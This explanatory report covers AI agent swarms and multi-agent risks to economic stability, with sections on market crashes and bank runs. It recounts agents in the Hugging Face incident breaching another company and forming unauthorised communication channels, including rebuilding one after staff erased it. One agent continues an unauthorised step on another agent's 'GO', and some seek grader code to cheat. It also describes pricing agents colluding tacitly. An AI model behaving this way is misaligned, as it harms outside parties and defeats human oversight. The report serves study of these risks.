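# AI agent swarms and uncontrolled AI development as shared economic risks for major powers

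## What are agent swarms, and why do governments worry about them?

An agent swarm is a group of hundreds or more AI agents that work at the same time and share information, too many for people to follow one by one. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little human direction between steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent asked to arrange a business trip searches for flights, compares prices, fills in the forms and pays, and its owner may see nothing until the tickets arrive.

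Swarms drew wide public attention in the summer of 2026, after about 1,200 agents run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* (CBS News, 2026) traces much of the growing fear to that attack. *Why ‘AI swarms’ have some experts calling for stricter regulation* (Wright, 2026) quotes Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said the concern was old but the models were now getting closer to what people had feared. In the same article, technology commentator Carmi Levy called the harm so far "fairly benign" but expected worse once people with bad intentions ran swarms.

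### How one model becomes thousands of agents

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers set during training. To run it, an operator loads the file onto chips in a data centre and gives it some text. The model produces more text, which may include commands to other software, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The results come back to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it.

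*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts each continuously running session of a model as one agent. Each session keeps its own record of its instructions and what has happened so far, but all the sessions use the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Starting another agent therefore takes more chips and electricity, but no new training.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, rather than a will of the agent's own. An agent can act outside its instructions without wanting anything, for example by reaching its goal in a way that nobody thought to forbid.

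Sometimes people build a swarm on purpose. The largest well-documented case began on September 1, 2026, when OpenAI set groups of agents to work on several famous unsolved problems in mathematics. One was whether a fluid flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff organised the work. Agents could send messages within their own group. Staff asked some groups to prove that a smooth flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. After nearly 100 agents had settled a related problem in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others,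 and they switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through.

About 88 hours after starting, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof that the equations can break down. Checking it by computer took another 17 hours. The work cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The agents sent 2.7 million messages on this one problem, or about 500 a minute. A person reading one message every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than two and a half years to read them all, even working every day. OpenAI's staff could steer the swarm as a whole, and the company says it monitored and isolated the agents throughout, but staff could not have read all the messages as they were sent. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, puts the limit of real human oversight at perhaps fewer than ten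 agents and wants governments to outlaw large swarms. His figure is a personal judgement, not an experimental result, and the mathematics case shows that people can direct a far larger group towards a goal. But with a group that large, they lose the chance to notice when one agent does something it should not.

A swarm can also form without a plan. Davenport notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to work individually but found a way to communicate. People who build a team of agents choose its size and know how its members communicate, so they can close those channels. An unplanned swarm is harder to stop because no one has a plan of it, and its operator may learn that it exists only from what it has done.

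Agents can affect others they never contact. Suppose that thousands of hotels use agents to set room prices and millions of travellers use agents to book. Each agent has its own owner and goal, and the agents message one another only to make or accept offers. When one agent sets a price, it changes what many others do a second later. These agents only meet in a market, so they are not a swarm, but they do form a multi-agent system, the broader term for several agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. No single operator can switch such a market off, which makes it in one respect harder to govern than OpenAI's 10,000 mathematicians.

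### How many agents there could be

The best available figures measure the capacity to run agents rather than the number at work. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published on November 18, 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of the technology, combines chip sales with a new index of how well each chip runs models. It estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference comes from chips that do more agent work per unit of arithmetic, so counting only chips, or only their raw speed, underestimates how many agents the world can run.

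Li and Bye estimated how many agents could run on the AI chips made from 2025 through 2027. They calculated the number of chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, and multiplied it by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They found that the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Because an agent can run day and night, it supplies about as many hours as four full-time employees, so the total would match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million people. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

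These projections are upper limits. Slow construction of data centres could delay the chips' arrival, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's. Li and Bye also say that demand may not keep up, which would leave many agents idle. Even a small fraction of the projected number would be far more agents than human supervisors could watch individually.

### Two worries that people often merge

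One worry is that agents deployed by companies, governments and individuals could disrupt markets, payments, jobs or public services, through error, through misuse or by all reacting in the same way at once. Another is that AI development could become too fast for anyone to direct, as AI companies increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI.

A thought experiment separates them. Imagine that every company stopped training new models tomorrow. The danger to the economy would remain, because existing agents would go on buying, selling and negotiating, and each month's new chips would allow more of them. Now imagine that companies went on training but sold no agents to anyone. Markets would be safe from agents for the time being, yet a laboratory could still use thousands of them on its own premises to design their successors. The remedies differ too. Central banks and market regulators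 can limit what an agent may do with money. Their rules have little grip on what happens inside a laboratory, where the main proposal is pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development so that safeguards can keep up. (A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time.)

Some evidence suggests that AI is taking on more of the work of AI development. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. This measures how much AI the researchers use, and is weaker evidence of how much faster their research goes. Growth at that rate cannot last long, since a year of it would multiply the value of that use about 4,000 times. But senior people in the industry take the prospect of AI improving itself seriously. Alexandr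 Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. OpenAI ended its announcement of the Navier–Stokes proof by saying that its aims may require "more deliberate choices about the pace of progress".

The two worries are easy to confuse. Davenport, for example, presents a ban on large swarms as a way to slow AI development. A ban would reduce the number of agents operating in the economy and hinder laboratories that use swarms for research, but it would not stop a laboratory from training a much stronger model and running it in small groups. The two problems do make each other worse, since a company that can put 10,000 agents on a mathematics problem can also put them on AI research, and the resulting models are soon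 used in the economy. A government still needs to know which problem a given measure addresses.

### Four terms

Economic stability means that markets, payments, employment and public finances keep working without sudden breakdowns. Most people notice it only when it fails, for example when wages arrive late or card payments stop working.

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads until a whole system stops working, not only one firm or machine. A car that stalls on a country lane delays only its driver, but the same fault at a city junction at rush hour can create a queue that blocks one junction after another until a whole district is at a standstill.

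State control is a government's practical ability to know what happens in its territory, make rules and enforce them. A city has this control over restaurants if it knows where the kitchens are, can set hygiene standards and can close kitchens that ignore them. Without all three abilities, it can't make restaurants meet hygiene standards.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or the process that produces new AI systems. A driver loses control of a car in the same way when its brakes and steering both fail on a steep hill.

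Weak state control and loss of control are different failures. If foreign agents traded in a country's markets without its government knowing, state control would be weak, but control would not be lost as long as the company running them could switch them off immediately. Worries about deployment mostly concern economic stability, systemic risk and state control. Loss of control is the central fear about development, though a deployed agent that nobody could stop would also be an example.

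### Why the United States and China come first

The United States and China build most of the world's frontier models and have its two largest economies. In the autumn of 2026, models from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, held the top places on Epoch AI's general capability index. The leading open-weight model (one whose file anyone may download) in Epoch AI's cybersecurity tests was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which was six to seven months behind the best closed models. During talks with China, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent called the two countries "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, Associated Press).

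Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Customs records do not show every route by which chips reach China. Epoch AI has found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled in through Malaysia. Still, about four fifths of the computing power that agents run on has gone to these two countries, so rules that both adopted would cover most of it.

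The American and Chinese governments do not decide independently how fast to develop AI. Sedensky reports that in September 2026 President Donald Trump resisted calls to slow AI development, saying a slowdown would help China catch up. Other countries have less say over the pace but would share the consequences. Because the American and Chinese economies trade with nearly every country, a breakdown in either would quickly cause problems for countries that had never built a frontier model.

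### What American officials mean by "super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, points out that SI keeps the definition American law already gives AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes that definition as covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This is broad enough to include a program that suggests films. The order also gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

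Nearly everywhere else, superintelligence (SI) means a hypothetical intellect far beyond human ability. Wang uses the word in that sense when he doubts that people could control a system a thousand times more capable than they are. Bessent uses it in the administration's sense. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) reports that, in a speech in New York on November 10, he described a new dialogue with China on SI and said that the need to manage risks would grow "as SI advances". The two governments had begun to talk about AI, including the models already on sale, but someone who knew only the usual meaning of SI might think they were negotiating over machines cleverer than any human being.

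The administration writes "Super Intelligence" and the industry usually writes "superintelligence", but the article on Bessent's speech uses the single word in the government's sense, so spelling is not a reliable guide to meaning. Usage also varies within the government. Giella found a State Department page that calls one programme its flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then says "AI" four times further down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep the old term, and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve the new one for models at or near the level that the word normally implies. The choice of definition can change what a proposal means. When Senator Bernie Sanders called in early December for a ban on superintelligence, he meant something more powerful than the advanced AI he wanted to pause, but under the definition in Trump's order the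 ban would also cover spam filters.

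## Why can many agents fail together when each seems to work?

A group of AI agents can fail even when every agent in it works as intended, because some failures depend on how the agents' actions interact. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, writes in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Two people who meet in a narrow corridor, for example, can block each other when both politely step towards the same wall. Testing each agent alone will not reveal this kind of failure.

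### Three ways for a group to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts group failures by whether the agents have the same goal and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an achievable outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, for example as sellers in a market.

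The group tested miscoordination with two driving models. They trained one version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to follow the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another to follow the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A separate model described road scenes to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The trained pair failed because each model had learned the correct behaviour for a different country.

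The experiment is small and its models are years out of date. Miscoordination is also the failure that better models are most likely to fix. Agents with the same goal have no reason to mislead one another, so one can announce its plan and the others can follow. Hammond and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as models improve, except where agents must decide in a split second or communication takes too many resources.

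Conflict is harder to fix because the agents' goals really do differ. Suppose five fishing companies have agents that share a lake holding 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left each month doubles, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the lake refills every time and the fishing can continue indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, and the agents empty the lake in the third. By then each has caught 32 tonnes, compared with 30 if they had all taken 10 a month, but from the fourth month on they would have caught more by taking 10. Each company still has a reason to take the extra two tonnes, because it keeps the whole gain and bears only part of the loss.

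Piatti and colleagues built a test called GovSim to see whether language models can manage shared resources, and Hammond and colleagues use it as their example of conflict. It put 15 models in charge of a fishing lake, a common pasture or the pollution from a group of factories. Even the most advanced models kept the resource going in only 54% of cases. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at calculating how much they can safely take. But they will not necessarily share better, because a more capable agent is also better at getting what its owner wants. If two owners have opposed interests, agents that serve them faithfully will also be in conflict.

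Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if everyone had one, the restaurants would look fully booked while standing half empty.

### High prices without an agreement

Collusion between people usually involves a meeting or a message. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), showed that AI agents can reach the same result without either. They had two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing products in a simulated market over 300 rounds. Each agent could see past prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from earlier rounds. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit, did not mention collusion, and gave them no way to message each other.

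Prices settled above the competitive level, at which neither seller could earn more by changing only its own price. The wording of the instructions affected prices considerably. When the researchers added a reminder that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, prices fell but stayed above the competitive level. From the agents' notes, the researchers found that concern about starting a price war helped keep prices high.

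A simple example shows why such an arrangement can last. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a round while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 18 that round, but the rival then matches the cut and both earn 4 a round from then on. Undercutting earns more than holding the price over two rounds (22 against 20) but much less over ten (54 against 100). An agent that plans far enough ahead and predicts that its rival will react will therefore keep its price high. It doesn't need to communicate with the rival, because it can see the rival's price.

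Collusion is easier in a simulated market with two sellers than in a real one, where new sellers can enter, customers can leave, and a dozen rivals are harder to coordinate than one. But Hammond and colleagues list Germany's retail petrol market as a historical case of algorithmic collusion, so the problem is not confined to simulations. It may also grow as models improve, because sellers keep prices high by planning ahead and predicting how rivals will respond.

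### How one error becomes many

The damage from any of these failures depends on how far the failure spreads. In a cascade, one agent's mistake becomes another agent's input. A purchasing agent misreads a delivery date, so a scheduling agent cancels a factory's night shift. A payroll agent then cuts the workers' pay, and a sales agent tells customers that their orders will be late. Only the first agent makes an error, and the rest respond sensibly to what they receive.

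Whether a cascade dies out depends on how many further failures each failure causes on average. If this average, r, is below 1, a single failure leads on average to 1/(1 − r) failures in total, including the first. That makes two failures when r is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. At 1 or above, the cascade may continue until it runs out of agents. The same arithmetic applies to epidemics, and it helps explain why Hammond and colleagues warn that a minor change in how agents connect can transform the behaviour of a whole network. A company that gives its agents a few more links to suppliers may notice no difference for months, until a small error spreads much further than any before it.

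Engineers usually guard against single errors by adding independent checks. Suppose three agents examine each invoice, the majority decides, and each agent is wrong about 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But if all three run on the same model and make mistakes on the same invoices, the majority will be wrong about 5% of the time, so the two extra checks don't reduce errors. This is an example of correlated behaviour, in which many agents make the same choice at the same time because they share a model, data or rules. In a market, it could lead thousands of agents to sell at once.

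Using many different models reduces the danger of herding, which comes from agents that behave alike, but agents that differ can produce chaos when they interact. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) classifies risks by the pattern of behaviour that emerges from a group, which nobody could predict by studying its members one at a time. It describes four patterns in a scenario about an electricity grid run partly by agents: trading agents that follow one another and make prices swing, sellers that collude without an agreement, chaotic prices when agents of different kinds interact, and forms of communication that agents develop by themselves. A second scenario, about social welfare, adds implicit social scoring, a rating of citizens that nobody set out to create.

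Darius and colleagues also distinguish sudden harm from slow harm. A mistake in an automated grid could black out a region in seconds, whereas social media's ranking algorithms have contributed to polarisation over years. Slow failures may never set off the alarms that can catch sudden ones, because each day looks much like the day before. The study shows how such harms could arise but does not estimate how likely they are, since its evidence comes from constructed scenarios and earlier literature.

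### What agents pass to one another

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of what happens when agents share information without permission. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages during security tests took part in the breach. Staff had seen warning signs in late May, but the people who dealt with a related fault in early July did not understand the significance of those signs.

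According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the messages the agents exchanged made the group far more capable than any member. Some agents searched for weaknesses while others concentrated on communication, and each could build on what the rest had found. But the messages also spread mistakes. Many agents already had the correct answer to their task but kept working for days because they had read, and told one another, that the answer alone was not enough to pass. The published version of the test had that rule, but OpenAI's version did not, so the extra work, including much of the attack, did not raise their scores.

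Instructions also spread between agents. In its written reasoning, one agent described a planned step against Hugging Face as unauthorised, and it paused. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as if someone with the authority to approve the step had done so. Agents can avoid miscoordination by following an announced plan, but unless they check who announced it, they will follow a bad plan as smoothly as a good one.

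Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data, but this did not stop the others. In a group that shares its discoveries, one willing agent can be enough to cause harm. If each agent independently had a 99% chance of refusing a harmful step, the chance that at least one of 100 agents would take it would be 63%, and with 700 agents it would be 99.9%. A 99% refusal rate in a safety test may therefore be reassuring about one agent but a very poor guide to how a swarm will behave.

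### What training and competition reward

Selection pressure partly explains why agents passed secret notes even though nobody at OpenAI asked for this. When people or markets keep whatever scores best, they also keep the behavior that produced the score, whether or not anyone approves of it.

During reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during one training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. Its researchers think this behaviour began in tasks where agents were allowed to work together and carried over to tasks where they were not. Attempts to cheat, such as by looking for hidden files or the code that marks the answers, also became more common, and training rewarded them. These behaviours matter most when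 agents can't solve a task honestly. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the security test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

Competition between firms can select in much the same way. Suppose a shop tries ten sets of instructions for its pricing agent and keeps the most profitable. The GPT-4 experiment suggests that the winning set may well lead to tacit collusion, and the shopkeeper can use it without ever learning why it works. Likewise, an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town will get better reviews than one that books a single table. A rule against designing agents to collude would miss both cases, because nobody designed these agents to collude.

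### Who answers for a group?

When one machine injures someone, investigators can usually trace the fault to its maker, owner or user, but when a group of agents causes harm, they may struggle even to identify which action caused it. Hammond and colleagues describe a technical version of this problem, called credit assignment, in which it can be unclear whose action led to a good or bad result when several agents learn together. A court would face the same problem with the factory's missing shifts. The purchasing agent made the first error, but the workers would have kept their pay if any later agent had questioned the date.

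Collusion without an agreement is also hard for competition authorities to act against, because they generally have to show that firms coordinated in some way. Two shops whose agents only watch each other's prices may never have communicated. Customers pay too much, even though each shop told its agent only to make a profit.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of risk, including multi-agent risk. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For most risks, the experts assigned the greatest responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments and regulators. They judged users and the wider public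 to be the most exposed but much less responsible.

The experts disagreed about how responsible infrastructure providers, the companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data, are for multi-agent risk. One expert thought them highly responsible because they carry the traffic between agents and could require proof of origin for every sensitive request. Saeri and colleagues regard the disagreement as largely one of values, about how much blame belongs to those who make harm possible rather than those who cause it directly. More data would not settle that question. They also warn that when many parties share responsibility, each may leave the problem to the others.

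### How serious do experts think the risk is?

Of the 24 risks in the Delphi study, the experts judged the most severe to be dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risk was not among these five, but the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 5% or more for each of the 24, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

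These percentages are better read as a measure of concern than as a forecast. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so only 109 of the 272 rated multi-agent risk.

The ranking may also understate the danger, because experts had to treat overlapping risks as separate. If a swarm attacked a bank, the damage could count as a cyberattack, a dangerous capability or a multi-agent failure. One expert described multi-agent systems as more a catalyst for other risks than a separate risk. The survey's last round closed eight months before the Hugging Face incident, so nobody on the panel had seen a swarm of that size act against another company.

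### What one laboratory incident can show

The incident shows that agents can find one another even when their operator intends to keep them apart, and that together they can do things nobody asked for. It also shows that a leading AI company can overlook the signs for weeks.

The breach does not show how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way. The model chiefly responsible was an unreleased OpenAI research model. The tests required agents to break into software, and some tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI had also not applied the safeguards it uses for customers. When its researchers later gave the model ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the same kind of test fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI's monitoring system was not running on these tests. Had it been running, it would have alerted security staff more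 than a day before the breach.

A 100-fold reduction is large, but many harmful attempts can remain when there are enough agents. If safeguards cut harmful attempts from one in 100 runs to one in 10,000, a service that handled a million runs a day would still see 100 attempts a day. The incident also doesn't show whether agents from rival companies would work together. The agents in July had the same maker and mostly ran on the same model, which may have made it easier for them to understand and trust one another's messages.

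### Are these just engineering faults?

A sceptic could blame the whole incident on familiar carelessness, without mentioning swarms, and argue that talk of emergent behaviour obscures this. The software had security flaws, nobody had switched on the monitoring, and a warning did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI's remedies fit this explanation: stronger isolation, compulsory monitoring and clearer rules about who can stop a test. The Delphi expert who called multi-agent systems a catalyst similarly argued that transparency and proper controls on individual systems could deal with the particular dangers.

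Much of this is right for the Hugging Face incident. Ordinary precautions would probably have prevented the breach or cut it short. But the fault did not behave like most engineering faults, which don't reappear elsewhere once repaired. In early July, OpenAI's staff rebuilt the system the agents had been using to communicate, which happened to erase their messages. Within days the agents had found another way to communicate.

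The sceptic's account fits the other cases less well. The two driving models each followed their training correctly, and the pricing agents followed their instructions. Since no individual agent was faulty, the remedy has to change how the agents deal with one another, for example through a common convention about which way to pull over.

Engineers solve problems of this kind. Aircraft avoid one another and power stations stay synchronized because people test how the parts work together and can order changes to any of them. OpenAI had that kind of control in July, so once it understood what was happening, it could stop the tests and isolate the model. Nobody would have that control over the agents of thousands of hotels and travellers.

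## How could agents destabilise financial markets?

Agents could destabilise a financial market by selling the same asset at the same time. For example, thousands of investors might hand their savings to agents that run on a few models and read the same news. If a report then suggested that a large company had overstated its profits, each agent could decide to sell the company's shares, and within minutes there would be far more sellers than buyers. Each decision might be sensible, since the shares might really be worth less, but the price could fall much further than the news justified because hardly anyone would be left to buy.

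Borrowed money can turn one fall in prices into a series of falls. Take a fund that owns $100 million of shares, bought with $80 million of loans and $20 million of its own money. Its lender requires the fund's own money to be at least 15% of the shares' value. If prices drop by 10%, the shares are worth $90 million and the fund's own money has halved to $10 million, or 11%. The lender then makes a margin call, a demand to put in more cash or repay part of the loan. Without spare cash, the fund has to sell about $23 million of shares, roughly a quarter of its holdings, even if its manager thinks they are cheap. That sale lowers prices again, and other funds get margin calls.

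Sell-offs can deepen and spread without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (November 26, 2026) reports that shares in AI companies fell sharply after the US midterm elections and that hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing. Something similar happened in South Korea, where funds that use borrowing to multiply daily price moves had to sell as prices fell. Neither episode spread far, but the Bank warns that in a more severe shock, losses on shares could lead global investors to sell in other markets, including government bonds. If AI agents started a sell-off in one country, it could reach that country's rivals in the same way.

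### The flash crash of 2010

Automated trading has already caused a brief market crash. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares was down about 9% at one point, and most of the fall and recovery took place within about half an hour. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly $1 trillion in value briefly disappeared and describes the crash as a case of algorithms with similar rules acting in step.

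US regulators found that one large automated order had helped to start the 2010 flash crash. The program sold stock-index futures at a fixed share of recent trading volume, whatever the price. As high-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange was enough for buyers to return.

These programs followed simple rules and could not read a news story, whereas agents built on language models can. These agents can therefore respond to far more situations, but they also have more ways to make the same mistake at the same time.

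### Why a little agreement matters so much

A short calculation shows how much correlated behaviour matters. Treat each agent's order as a random number, positive for buying and negative for selling, with a variance of 1. Variance measures how widely the orders scatter, and its square root, the standard deviation, gives their typical size. The correlation ρ measures how closely two agents' orders move together, from 0 for unrelated orders to 1 for identical ones. For n agents, the variance of the total is:

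n + n(n − 1)ρ

If each of n agents is equally likely to buy or sell one unit of an asset, and the correlation between any two agents' trades is ρ, the variance of their net purchases is n + n(n − 1)ρ. The first term comes from each agent's own variation, and the second comes from pairs of agents that tend to trade in the same direction. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0, the variance is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 32, because most purchases cancel most sales. With a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 100,900 and the standard deviation is about 318. The market then has to absorb a typical imbalance about ten times as large, although the correlation would be hard to notice by watching only two of the agents.

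Adding agents cannot remove the risk created by correlated orders. In the version of this formula that Ross and colleagues use, the variance of the average order is (1 − ρ)/n + ρ, where n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their orders. The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the second stays the same. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents spread risk only about as well as ten independent ones.

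Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations to find out how alike real models are. They removed the part of each model's response explained by the gap between a share's price and its true value, then compared what was left. Averaging these remainders over even an unlimited number of such models would still leave about half the variance of a single model. If that figure held for 1,000 agents in a market, the standard deviation of their total orders would be about 700 times that of one agent's orders.

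More capable models also behaved more alike, while coming from the same company made no clear difference. This evidence is weak because the study tested only seven models. They make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent and the result looks stronger than it is. The most capable model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also well behind the best models of late 2026.

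### What firm-by-firm supervision misses

In the calculation above, each agent has a variance of 1 whether the correlation is 0 or 0.1. A supervisor who examined 1,000 firms one at a time would therefore find no difference between the two cases. Detecting the correlation requires comparing the firms' behaviour on the same day.

Most current guidance is for individual firms. On June 10, 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among large economies, published a consultation report with 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI. The FSB (2026) strongly encouraged the boards and senior managers of financial institutions to use them when planning strategy and managing risk. According to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), the practices cover areas such as board oversight, the choice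 of models, data, human oversight and cyber risk. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) also mentions risks from outside suppliers. The FSB has since finalised the practices.

A bank that follows these useful precautions should know which outside model it depends on. But it may not know how many of its competitors depend on the same one, and it cannot make them switch.

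A firm may not fully understand its own agents. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how a bank will use it, and that the bank may not know those weaknesses. They conclude that regulation must also cover developers, and that reviewing conduct afterwards is a poor way to manage the risk.

### A formal case for limiting shared models

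When many agents share a model, they can all fail at once. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, compare this with independent errors that do the same average harm. Suppose each of 1,000 agents makes a costly error on one day in 100. If the errors are independent, about ten agents fail on a typical day, and rarely more than 20. If all the errors come from a fault in the shared model, all 1,000 agents fail together on one day in 100, and none fail on the other 99. Both cases average ten failures a day, but only the second could bring down a financial system.

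The measure of this danger is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. The main result is that when agents share a model, adding more of them cannot reduce expected shortfall below a certain level.

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that when harm is irreversible, monitoring cannot remove the floor. Only advance measures can, such as removing an agent's ability to perform the dangerous action or reducing dependence on one model. This conclusion rests on strong assumptions, including that no review can intercept the irreversible action and that its probability does not depend on what the controllers do while the agents are running. Both may hold for a payment that becomes final in a second, but they fail if a bank can hold a suspicious payment for ten minutes. They also fit share prices less well, since prices can recover, as they did in 2010.

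All the numbers in the monograph are illustrative and not calibrated to a real market. Nagaraj and Lee prove that the floor exists under their assumptions, but how high it would be in practice is unknown.

### What happens when agents trade

In simulated markets, agents often make prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues built a market for one share whose true value started at $100, jumped to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were language-model agents that could see a noisy estimate of the true value. As agents replaced the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) similarly reports that language models in its experimental markets relied more on underlying value than people do and did not produce the large bubbles that human traders create.

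The benefit disappeared when Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same bad information. In each round, the agents read eight comments, all claiming that the estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high. In a market made up entirely of agents, the average pricing error was then five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% to 68% of the agents' orders, depending on the model, moved the price towards the true value, compared with all of them under ordinary, mixed commentary. The test was severe because the comments were unanimous, never stopped and told the agents to trade on the lower figure, whereas real investors usually hear from someone who disagrees.

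Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied how falling prices could lead to more selling. They first asked three language models to manage a holding of 300 shares in a range of market conditions. When there was no news, the models reacted differently to price changes. One never traded, another usually sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, and the third often bought after a fall. But when the models were given a report that regulators were investigating the company, one sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold in every case, nearly always selling the whole holding. Models that behave differently when there is no news may therefore all sell together when bad news arrives.

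Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with up to 800 agents that made decisions in these ways. When they added 400 agents that sell as prices fall, a crash the size of the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. In a separate test, a single false news report led 400 agents to crash the market in every run.

The simulated market was small. Its 400 agents held 120,000 shares worth $12 million, a tiny fraction of the trade in a large company's shares. Doing the same damage in a bigger market would take many more agents, or richer ones. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, calls flash crashes and simultaneous exits plausible but finds a lack of studies on how agents affect markets at scale. The experiments show how agents could cause or deepen a crash, but they cannot yet be used to estimate how likely that is.

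### Deposits that leave within minutes

A bank run works similarly, with withdrawals instead of sales. Banks lend out most of the money they take in, so they can't repay all their customers at once. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in one day without using AI agents. Agents could withdraw money faster, even while their owners were asleep.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of deposits and can pay out $15 billion at once. Agents manage a fifth of the deposits and are instructed to find the best interest rate. When a rival raises its rate, the agents try to withdraw $20 billion within minutes, and the bank has to borrow or sell loans and bonds quickly. If the customers had moved the same sum themselves over a month, the bank would have lost about $1 billion each working day and could have raised its own rate in time.

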